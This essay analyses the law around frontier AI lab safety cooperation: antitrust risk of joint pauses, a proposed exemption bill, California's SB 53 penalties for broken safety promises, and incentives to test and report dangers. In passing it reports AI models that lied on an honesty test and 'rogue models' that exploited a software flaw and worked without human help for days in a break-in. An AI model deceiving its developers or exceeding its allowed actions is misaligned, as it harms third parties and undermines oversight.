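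### How courts would judge cooperation on safety

Courts treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors, including price fixing and output restrictions, as illegal per se. The plaintiff only has to prove that the agreement exists, and the court does not consider the reasons for it. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harms to competition against its benefits to competition. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that a joint pause risks per se treatment because it is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, the Supreme Court said that courts ordinarily condemn output limits outright because "the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high."

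Labs could also draw on the same case, in which the Court recognized that some industries need agreements between competitors to have a product at all. A sports league, for example, can't exist unless its teams agree on rules. The comparison is weak, though, because labs can plainly sell models without agreeing to pause. Felstead (2025) points out in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that courts may also avoid the per se rule when they have little experience with an arrangement. A joint AI pause would be new to most judges.

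Even under the rule of reason, a court might find a joint pause illegal, because safety is not obviously a benefit to competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lower the quality of their work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI labs, since the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who never bought anything from them.

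Shared testing carries less antitrust risk than an agreement to slow down, because it resembles ordinary joint research, which courts usually judge under the rule of reason. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, but only on models already available to the public. The labs may have left out unreleased models because they feared regulators, according to *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026). Testing unreleased models would catch problems earlier, but it would also show each lab what its rival was about to sell.

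Incident sharing should usually fall under the rule of reason too. If Lab A warns Lab B that hackers have found a way around a common safeguard, the warning doesn't limit what either lab sells. The legal risk grows if the labs also share prices, costs or launch dates, or reach an understanding that both will hold back.

A lab that pauses alone does not violate Section 1, which requires an agreement, and rivals do not conspire merely by watching and copying one another. Conditional promises are legally awkward because a lab that publicly promises to wait if its rivals wait has made something like an offer. Four paying subscribers to AI services made roughly this argument on September 18, 2026, when they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in *Buist v. Anthropic*. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), they treat Amodei's September essay on pacing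 as the offer and his competitors' public replies as the acceptance. Their complaint cites no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own.

### What a lost case could cost

A successful private plaintiff in an antitrust case collects treble damages, or three times the harm. Suppose Lab A has 10 million subscribers, and a jury finds that the joint delay made each subscription worth $3 less. The harm is $30 million, so Lab A pays $90 million. In the earlier table of payoffs, Lab A gained $20 million if both labs waited and nothing if both shipped. If Lab A's chance of losing the lawsuit is above about 22% (20 divided by 90), its expected damages exceed the gain from waiting together, even before it pays its own lawyers.

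The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can both sue, and the department can also prosecute. The Sherman Act allows criminal fines of up to $100 million for a company and prison terms of up to ten years for individuals, though prosecutors would have little reason to seek prison for an openly announced safety pause. State attorneys general and customers can also sue, and a federal administration that supports the pause cannot stop them.

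### The coordinated pausing scheme

*Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, gives the most detailed plan for a joint pause. The plan starts with tests of frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping to develop biological weapons. A pause begins whenever a model fails a set of these tests. Alaga and Schuett leave open what counts as failing. They want a high threshold because a pause is so disruptive, but warn that one set too high would miss dangerous models.

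The lab whose model failed stops training it, does not release it, and stops developing and releasing similar models. It also restricts access to similar models already in use and holds back related research so that others can't quickly reproduce the danger. The other labs then learn of the result and do the same with their own similar models. Since a lab can't restrict a model that people have already downloaded, Alaga and Schuett say participants should not release the weights of frontier models.

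During the pause, the developer isolates the model, studies why it failed, tries to make it safer and adds controls on its use. Work restarts once the model meets a safety threshold, which could be stricter than the one that triggered the pause, with harder and more varied tests. The plan has four versions, which differ mainly in who runs it. The risk ratings below summarize Felstead's legal analysis.

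| Version | Who tells other labs | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when work restarts | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | The lab, by publishing its results | No one, though the public and whistleblowers apply pressure | Each lab | Low |
| Pausing agreement | The lab whose model failed | The other labs, through contract penalties | The labs together | High |
| Mutual auditor | A shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor | Medium |
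| Legal requirement | A regulator | The regulator | The regulator | None |

Voluntary pausing carries the least antitrust risk of the options labs can adopt without a new law, but it is also the weakest, since any lab can ignore the pressure to pause. A contract would bind the labs but expose them to antitrust claims. A plaintiff would use the same terms that make the pause credible, such as duties to notify, compliance checks and penalties for cheating, to prove an agreement.

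Alaga and Schuett favor the mutual auditor, where each lab signs a separate contract with the same outside tester and the labs never contract with each other. They expect this to avoid the antitrust problem, but note that they are not antitrust experts. Felstead is less confident, because one lab's failed test would still stop another lab's sales. Objective tests that leave the auditor little discretion would strengthen the labs' case for being judged under the rule of reason and make the pause harder to abuse. Alaga and Schuett warn that if labs could choose among several auditors, a lab that had fallen behind might try to trigger a pause to catch up.

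### Forms of protection

Agency guidance is the quickest remedy. In 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC said that antitrust law should not be a "roadblock" to legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information, and they could make a similar statement about AI. In December 2024, they withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors without replacing them, and they have since asked for public comments on a replacement. But guidance only describes how the federal agencies intend to act, so Lab A's customers could still sue for the $90 million.

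A company can also ask for advance review of a specific plan through a "business review" letter from the Justice Department or an advisory opinion from the FTC. A letter is more useful than general guidance because it addresses the actual contract. But it has the same weakness against private lawsuits, and it often takes months, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. A six-week pause could be over before the letter arrived.

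The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason. It also limits private plaintiffs to their actual damages, which would cut the damages Lab A might owe from $90 million to $30 million. The act's definition of a joint venture could cover shared safety testing, but companies must notify the government of a formal arrangement, which is impractical when two engineers need to compare notes on an attack the same afternoon. The act also excludes agreements to restrict output, so it would not cover a joint pause. Felstead suggests amending it to allow output limits that demonstrably reduce a risk, under a process that is transparent, limited in time and open to review.

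A statutory exemption would go further and remove liability for companies that meet its conditions. Congress passed one in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, after the agencies' 2014 statement had failed to settle companies' doubts. However, an American exemption would not protect labs from European competition law, and they sell in Europe too.

If the government orders a pause, the labs need no exemption, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. A federal waiting period like the one Amodei proposed would work this way. Felstead calls legislation that requires labs to stop at specified capability thresholds the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. Such legislation would bind labs that would never have signed a contract, and elected officials, instead of competitors, would decide how much delay the public should accept.

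### The Banks and Schiff bill

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced an antitrust exemption bill on July 23, 2026, and two representatives introduced it in the House. Schiff's office, in *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), presented it mainly as a defense against foreign "distillation", which means training a model on the outputs of another developer's model. Google's endorsement, published by Banks's office (2026), mentions threat intelligence and common standards but not pauses.

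The U.S. Senate bill *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange information or assistance about AI security risks, or agree to reduce those risks by "delaying or otherwise limiting" the release, use, development, training or testing of AI. The covered risks include help with biological or cyber weapons, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, theft by hostile states, and AI that people can no longer properly oversee or shut down. Self-improving AI is also covered if it creates a substantial risk of one of these outcomes.

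Lab A and Lab B could probably use the bill for their six-week contract, since a model that breaks into well-defended networks may help someone build a cyber weapon. Before starting, they would send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They would not need approval or a reply.

If customers sued anyway, the exemption would work as an affirmative defense. The labs would have to prove that they acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing the risk, with no more than an insubstantial part of the action serving any other purpose. This could be hard to prove, because each lab wanted a joint pause partly to avoid losing customers. A plaintiff could call that a commercial purpose, since a lab that cared only about safety could have paused alone. The labs could answer that a joint pause is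 also safer, because it holds back both dangerous models, and a court might well agree. But their lawyers couldn't promise this in advance, and the bill's main purpose is to provide certainty.

The Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee, and PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026) lists no later activity. The administration also opposes the bill and dismissed the AI companies' request for an exemption as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

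### Whether existing law is enough

Many antitrust specialists think the labs don't need an exemption. Most of the experts on a panel in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) rejected one, though several wanted agency guidance or faster review letters. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks labs have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Others doubt the companies' motives. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety regulation and permission to jointly limit development, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push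 For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

Supporters of an exemption reply that legal uncertainty stops cooperation long before a judge rules on it. Just Security reports that lab employees often blame their companies' lawyers, who can't confidently tell researchers that they may call a counterpart at another lab. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, testified that antitrust concerns had made its members cautious about discussing even how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it at all. Small companies outside the forum have fewer lawyers and fewer ways to cooperate.

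This evidence comes mostly from people who want the law changed, including the article's writers, who helped develop the bill. A lab that doesn't want to help its rivals can also use antitrust law as an excuse. Fear of the law hasn't prevented all cooperation between labs. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption, and its policy chief confirmed that it had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to Stan.

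The plaintiffs in *Buist* sued within a week of Amodei's essay. They cite his request for a "narrow waiver" as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and OpenAI's decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent. A lab that openly asks whether cooperation is legal thus gives plaintiffs evidence against it, a risk it could avoid by never discussing safety with its rivals. Whether or not the lawsuit succeeds, cautious lawyers can point to it as an example of that risk.

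Relying on existing law makes much more sense for testing and incident sharing than for pauses. Testing and incident sharing don't normally reduce what companies sell, so guidance could settle most doubts about them, but a pause reduces sales by design. One member of the Chamber's panel noted that the *Professional Engineers* decision arguably forbids courts from accepting less competition in exchange for more safety. If it does, even a sincere and well-designed pause could lose in court. Guidance can't change a Supreme Court precedent, so labs that want a binding pause probably need a statute.

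### How an exemption could shelter a cartel

Suppose Lab A and Lab B each have 10 million subscribers paying $20 a month, and both expect their next models to start a price war that cuts the price to $15. Each month of delay is worth $50 million to each lab, and six months are worth $300 million. The labs could announce a joint safety pause to get that delay. A highly capable model will often pose some risk on the bill's list, so they could cite a real danger and exaggerate only how long it took to fix.

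The duty to give notice makes this scheme riskier for the labs, because the Justice Department would know about the pause from the start and could ask a court to stop it. But the bill keeps the notices secret from the public, so customers, smaller rivals and outside researchers could not check the labs' reasons. Some secrecy is sensible, because a notice may describe a weakness that hackers could use. The department could still publish the length and scope of each pause without revealing the weakness.

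Narrow limits on the exemption help only if someone enforces them. An earlier version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), required notice to the FTC as well as the Justice Department. It also withdrew the exemption if either agency found that companies were acting in bad faith or "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts." The July bill dropped both provisions. The Justice Department can now defeat a valid exemption only by showing that the pause is likely to increase AI security risks overall. A pause with a small safety benefit and enormous harm to customers could therefore remain protected, as long as the labs proved their purpose. Under the earlier wording, however, labs could lose their protection whenever an agency changed its mind. Congress could instead require that a pause be no longer or broader than the risk justifies, and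 let a court decide whether it meets that standard.

The bill forbids price fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts and exchanges of price or cost information, but this ban applies only to the exemption for sharing information, not to pauses. The drafters may have left pauses out because an agreement to restrict who can use a model already resembles a boycott or a divided market. That doesn't explain why labs planning a pause would need to discuss prices. The exclusive-purpose test should catch labs that do, but an explicit ban on discussing prices would be easier to enforce and would not reduce safety.

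The bill sets no expiry date for the exemption or any pause under it. An end date for the whole exemption would force Congress to review it, but could also expose labs to antitrust suits in the middle of a justified pause. The news site ArcaMax reported in June 2026 that long-term renewal of the 2015 cybersecurity law had stalled, partly over objections to a federal agency. Putting a time limit on the protection for each pause instead would avoid that problem. If protection ended after 60 days unless an independent evaluator confirmed that the danger remained, Lab A and Lab B would have time to fix a real vulnerability, but they could not delay a price war for six months just by claiming there was still a danger.

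## When a company is held to its own safety promises

A lab that makes safety promises on its own faces little antitrust risk, but since January 2026 California has been able to fine it under SB 53 for breaking them. That fine is part of P, the expected penalty for broken promises in the earlier sum. The law lets each large developer write most of the standard it must meet, so a lab that promises more has more commitments it can be fined for breaking.

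### What SB 53 requires

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text of the act in AGORA's database of AI laws, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, outside assessment, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of using its own models internally. But a developer can describe its approach to outside assessment without promising to arrange any. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) confirms that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures.

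Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how they manage it, or (for large developers) whether they follow their framework. The exception for reasonable, good-faith statements applies only to this ban. A lab that honestly misreads its own framework might therefore avoid a fine for saying it complied but still be fined for not complying.

The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue to collect it. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million and required independent audits starting in 2030, according to the committee. The act doesn't define what counts as one violation, so a month-long lapse might count as one violation or thirty.

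### How strict a promise pays best

Let s stand for strictness, the share of its safety measures that a lab promises in terms specific enough for an outsider to check. At s = 0 it promises only to consider things, and at s = 1 it commits to every measure in detail. R(s) is what the lab gains in reputation with customers, recruits and governments. p(s) is the chance that it breaks a promise and someone proves it. If a proven breach costs L, the lab chooses s to maximize

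R(s) − p(s) × L

Suppose that R(s) = 20 × (2s − s²), in millions of dollars. The gain is $15 million at s = 0.5 and $20 million at s = 1, because the first specific promises impress people more than the last ones. Suppose also that p(s) = s²/2, which puts the chance of a proven breach at 12.5% for a half-strict framework and 50% for a fully strict one. A little more strictness then adds to the gain at a rate of 40 × (1 − s) and to the expected cost at a rate of s × L. The lab stops where the two are equal:

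s = 40/(40 + L)

| Cost of a proven breach (L) | Strictness the lab chooses | Chance of a proven breach |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (SB 53's maximum for one violation) | 0.98 | 48% |
| $10 million (the earlier bill's maximum) | 0.80 | 32% |
| $100 million (a fine plus lawsuits and lost business) | 0.29 | 4% |

The numbers are invented, but they show that a $1 million fine barely discourages strict promises. A developer counts as "large" only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, and $1 million is 0.2% of that, or about 18 hours of sales. OpenAI's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $6.7 billion, or about $1 million every 20 minutes. If SB 53 leads labs to make vaguer promises, the reason is probably the other consequences of a proven breach.

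### Disputes over what companies promised

In the simplest case, the August 2025 policy of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later xAI released the coding model Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time, according to Gallagher's article for the watchdog group the Midas Project, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a coding model. Gallagher replies that losing control of a model is arguably more dangerous when the model acts on its own, as coding agents do.

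The Information reported in the week that Newsom signed SB 53 that AI Lab Watch, another watchdog, had spotted the violation. The act was not yet in force, so xAI could not be fined under it. But the case shows why a lab might avoid numerical limits. An outsider could prove the breach by comparing two figures, whereas a promise to keep dishonesty "acceptably low" would have been almost impossible to break. xAI's later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, just inside the limit.

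The first dispute under SB 53 concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. It was the first release that OpenAI rated "High" in cybersecurity, according to the technical report published with it, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). The model passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking evaluations and completed 80% of the scenarios in the company's simulated networks, up from 53% for its predecessor. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a High rating brings extra safeguards, including some against a model that deceives its developer or sabotages research inside the company. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them.

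OpenAI replied that its framework was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require those safeguards only when high hacking ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. It said the model had not shown such autonomy, but admitted that it had no robust test for it and relied on substitutes. A spokesperson said the company was confident it had complied with SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the act, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

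The system card contains evidence for both sides. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation observed the model still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours, which suggests considerable autonomy. But in a test by the security firm Irregular, the model solved none of the challenges that required planning and carrying out attacks in several stages. OpenAI also disclosed that it was monitoring internal use only after the fact, and that this would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against these risks.

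Much of the case against OpenAI came from its own caution and candor. It rated the model High without definitive evidence, because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached that level. It then disclosed the ambiguity and the weakness of its tests. If it had waited for proof, the disputed duty would not have arisen. Still, OpenAI announced the narrower reading in the same document it used to launch the model, when that reading suited it best.

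The next dispute was about the framework's highest level, "Critical". OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" of a model at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. After the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, Calvin and others argued that at least one of the models involved appeared to meet the definition (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*). The models had found and exploited a previously unknown software flaw and worked without human help for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, read the policy the same way but noted that the definition calls for exploits "of all severity levels", so a model might have to break into the core of an operating system to qualify. OpenAI pointed to its continuing review and did not say whether the models met the standard.

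OpenAI did act on the promise the following month. On August 7 it said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had Critical hacking ability. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements and slowed the model's development, as its framework required. By September it had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, its first model to do so, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

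This is the best evidence that a company's own framework can slow it down. It is weaker evidence of the power of a $1 million fine, because OpenAI was under intense scrutiny at the time. Fifteen state attorneys general had told the company in a letter dated August 3 that it might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026).

### What regulators have done

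No regulator has publicly fined a lab under SB 53 for any of these disputes. In February, the California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating GPT-5.3-Codex. The office opened a formal investigation only after the Hugging Face break-in, and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

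California then sued OpenAI on November 16, according to Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public with assurances about monitoring and secure testing, and "failed to comply with its own internal policies." The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. OpenAI responded that it had published technical reports, notified affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards, according to the Digital Compliance Bureau's *California v. OpenAI*.

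Such a lawsuit can cost much more than the SB 53 fine. Bonta wants money and an injunction, which could require OpenAI to change how it tests and trains models. OpenAI has said that its new safeguards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. Litigation also brings discovery, in which each side can demand the other's internal documents. The fifteen attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of material, including all its policies for safe testing and any internal complaints about safeguards. A lab with many detailed policies gives its opponents more to compare with its conduct, and plaintiffs in injury suits can use the same documents.

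Private plaintiffs can't collect the SB 53 fine, but they can sue under other laws. In November, four nonprofits filed the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against five AI developers. In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a plaintiff in Hawaii describes asking for a pause until OpenAI adopts measures it has called necessary, including devoting 20% of resources to alignment and safety research, as it had earlier pledged. A company that had never made that pledge would not have faced that demand.

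Breaches are also becoming easier to detect. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against safety staff who report violations to the attorney general, and those employees know what to look for when a promise is specific. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that Bonta's office plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

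All this suggests L is closer to $100 million than to $1 million when a broken promise accompanies harm. The promise causes only part of that loss, because Bonta's nuisance claim rests on the danger OpenAI's testing created, and a lab that had promised nothing could face the same claim. When a broken promise harms nobody, as with GPT-5.3-Codex so far, the visible consequence has been bad publicity.

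### Whether the law made frameworks weaker

Anthropic's conduct is the best evidence that SB 53 changed what a lab was willing to promise. Shortly before the act took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it, alongside the company's older and more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher describes the new document as significantly thinner, with levels of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. Fear of legal liability explains this split better than competition does, because a company worried only about rivals would have had little reason to keep its detailed promises while moving its legal duties to a shorter document.

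Competition looks like the more likely reason Anthropic removed its pause commitment in February 2026. The commitment was in the voluntary policy, and the company cited competition when removing it. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", although he doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions because of it. That pressure comes from what a company loses by slowing down, and it would exist without any fine.

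Some weakening also came before the law. OpenAI added its clause about less careful competitors in April 2025, five months before Newsom signed the act. In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that labs would discard safety policies that became inconvenient, because investors would not tolerate the lost profit.

Vague wording helps a company whether or not it chose that wording for legal reasons. Google's framework promises new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". In February 2026, an updated Gemini 3 Deep Think mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first told the Midas Project that the evaluations of the earlier model applied, then said it had run additional ones. Companies have also responded vaguely to AB 2013, another California law requiring disclosures from AI developers. According to LawAI,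 a legal research group, OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures appear to be "high-level and general".

SB 53 probably led labs to promise less in legally binding documents, while competition did more than the law to weaken their voluntary policies. This conclusion relies heavily on one company and on a watchdog's account, and the watchdog wants stricter rules. A better test would compare how frameworks changed at developers just above and just below the $500 million threshold, though there may be too few such developers. A thin framework can also be an improvement if the company had none before. Gallagher cites the International AI Safety Report's finding that twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025.

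### Why promises need a penalty

Defenders of SB 53 can reply that a promise nobody can enforce deserves no credit. Suppose that a strict framework gives any lab a reputational benefit worth $20 million, and that the chance of a proven breach is 5% for a careful lab and 60% for a careless one. If a breach costs $1 million, both labs gain by promising, so customers can't tell from the promise which lab is careful. If a breach costs $100 million, the careful lab expects to lose $5 million and still promises, but the careless lab expects to lose $60 million and doesn't. Only the careful lab gains by promising when a breach costs between about $33 million and $400 million.

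By this measure, SB 53's fine is much too small. Yet in the strictness model, a cost of $100 million made the lab promise far less. The results differ because the lab in that model had a 50% chance of breaching a fully strict framework, while the careful lab here has only a 5% chance. Heavy penalties discourage careless labs from posing as careful ones, but they also lead careful labs to make vague promises if honest mistakes and unclear wording often cause breaches. Ideally, a law would penalize deliberate breaches heavily and honest mistakes lightly.

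### Possible repairs

A legal minimum for the content of safety frameworks would reduce the advantage of promising little. It could require every large developer to monitor its models during training, or to commission outside tests before release. OpenAI, which lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, asked California in August 2026 to add requirements for monitoring and stronger cybersecurity during development. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, warned that such rules could protect OpenAI by raising costs for smaller competitors, though he thought they might also be necessary.

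Gallagher reports the policy writer Dean Ball's view that the technology is changing too fast for lawmakers to define the best standards, and largely agrees that lawmakers should not write the technical details. Gallagher's model is financial accounting, in which an expert nonprofit writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the nonprofit. Under a similar arrangement for AI, companies wouldn't write their own rules and legislators wouldn't have to write technical ones. But a minimum standard doesn't reward a lab for exceeding it. In the example with L at $100 million, a required strictness of 0.5 would raise the lab's choice from 0.29 to 0.5, but the lab would still have no reason to promise more.

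A state can also negotiate stronger promises with one company, though these don't bind its rivals. California did this when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, and said it had won concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025).

Dividing each framework into binding and aspirational commitments could encourage labs to promise more than the minimum. A lab would be liable for breaking a binding commitment, but would only have to explain publicly why it missed an aspirational one. Anthropic's two documents already resemble this arrangement, and they show that a company can weaken it by putting nearly everything important in the aspirational part. The division would work better if the law set a minimum for the binding part. Honesty rules should cover both parts, so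 that a lab can't advertise a goal it doesn't intend to pursue.

SB 53 requires a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification, but gives it 30 days to do so. A lab could weaken a rule, release a model under the weaker version and explain itself weeks later. Requiring notice before a weaker rule takes effect would prevent this. It would also have made OpenAI publish its narrower reading of the safeguards before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, if the law treated such a reading as a change. Stricter rules could still take effect immediately. But labs may hesitate to try a new safeguard if they can't drop it quickly when it fails, so the law could let them label a promise as a trial and give it an end date.

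The act gives companies no general right to correct a breach before facing a penalty, although a court can take severity into account. A 30-day correction period would suit a missing document or a late annual review, but not the release of a dangerous model, since attackers could use the model during those 30 days and nobody can recall published weights. Lawmakers could also deny the correction period to repeat offenders, so that companies don't expect every first breach to go unpunished.

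Penalties could also depend on the danger a company creates instead of the gap between its promises and its conduct. Suppose Lab A promises ten tests of its safeguards and runs nine, while Lab B promises only to "consider" testing and runs two. Under SB 53, Lab A has violated its framework and Lab B has not, even if Lab B's model is more dangerous. A court could reduce Lab A's fine because the missing test mattered little, but it could not fine Lab B for violating its framework.

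Measuring danger before anyone is harmed is difficult, as the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex's autonomy showed. Lawmakers could avoid some of that difficulty by setting a few broad penalty levels in advance. The largest penalty would be for releasing a highly capable model without legally required safeguards, and a much smaller one would be for breaking a promise that went beyond the law. If the law required five tests, Lab A would face a small penalty for skipping the tenth test it had promised, enough to give the promise some weight, and Lab B would face a much larger one for running only two.

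## When looking for danger and reporting it creates legal risk

A lab can keep every promise it has made and still lose money because it discovered a danger in its own model. In the earlier example, Lab A lost an expected $15 million (D) because it ran a test, found that its model could break into a well-defended network, and wrote the result down. A lab can avoid that cost by keeping a known danger to itself or by never looking for one. Silence and failure to look need different remedies, because a law that forces companies to report every danger they know about may also encourage them to look for fewer.

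### What a company should pay for reporting itself

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell worked out the basic economics in a 1994 paper, "Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior". Suppose a company has broken a rule. If it stays silent, the regulator finds out with probability p and fines it F, so silence costs pF on average. If it reports itself, it pays a certain amount r. A company that cares only about money reports when

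r ≤ pF

If the penalty for staying silent (F) is $1 million and the probability of being caught (p) is 0.2, silence costs $200,000 on average. A regulator that fines people more than that when they report a danger will receive almost no reports.

An 80% discount doesn't make breaking the rule more attractive, because the company expects to lose $200,000 by breaking it with or without the discount. But if r fell to $50,000, a violation that earned the company $100,000 would become profitable. The regulator should therefore set r at pF or just below.

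The regulator also learns about many more violations. Suppose 100 of 1,000 companies break the rule, and inspectors visit 200 at random and find every violation at those companies. Without self-reporting, they catch about 20 violators and collect $20 million. With r just under $200,000, all 100 violators report and pay almost the same total. Inspectors then need only 180 visits to keep the chance of inspection at 20% for the 900 companies that did not report, and they can make sure that all 100 violators fix the problem.

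Lawsuits make reporting harder to encourage. If victims who learn of the violation can win damages L, and a report leads to such a suit with probability q, the condition becomes

r + qL ≤ p(F + L)

Suppose the suit would cost the company L = $3 million. Silence then costs $800,000 on average, while a report that makes the suit certain costs $3 million even if the regulator charges no fine. With no fine, the company reports only if q, the chance that a report leads to the suit, is below about 27%. A regulator that wants to hear about violations may therefore have to limit who else sees the reports.

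The first formula also applies to a lab deciding whether to report a critical safety incident when state law requires it. Here F is the $1 million maximum fine for a first violation. If the state would discover a failure to report one time in five, the lab can expect to save money by staying silent whenever reporting would add more than $200,000 to its other expected costs. A serious lawsuit can cost more than that before trial. The chance of discovery is probably higher than one in five if the incident has outside victims or many employees know about it.

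### Why a company might not look

Mandatory disclosure can discourage companies from testing their products, and a regulator can't obtain results from tests that nobody ran. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models companies that can pay to learn how much harm their products cause. If disclosure is voluntary, a company publishes good results and withholds bad ones. Its silence makes buyers only somewhat suspicious, because it may never have tested. If disclosure is mandatory, a company that tests must publish bad results too. Testing is then worth less to companies, so fewer of them do it.

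To see the size of the effect, take a product that is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. Its maker earns $100 million if buyers know it is safe, $36 million if they know it is dangerous, and $64 million if they know that nobody has tested it. Under voluntary disclosure, suppose half of all companies test. Two-thirds of the silent companies have then never tested and one-third are hiding a bad result, so buyers are somewhat warier and a silent company earns $54 million. (The figures are invented, and assume that demand falls in a straight line as the price and the expected harm rise.)

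| Disclosure rule | Average profit with a test | Profit without a test | What the test is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | $77 million | $54 million | $23 million |
| Mandatory | $68 million | $64 million | $4 million |

A company would run a $10 million test under the voluntary rule but skip it under the mandatory one. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either rule can be better for society. Mandatory disclosure gives buyers everything that companies know, but companies know less because they run fewer tests. The model concerns harm to customers, who can refuse to buy from a company that discloses nothing, whereas the victims of an AI-assisted break-in may never have dealt with the lab.

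Liability rules affect a company's incentive to test for risk. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) summarizes Shavell's 1992 result on this. Under strict liability, where a company pays for any harm it causes however careful it was, the company has the right incentive to learn about risk. Under negligence, where it pays only if it was careless, the incentive depends on what courts count as careless.

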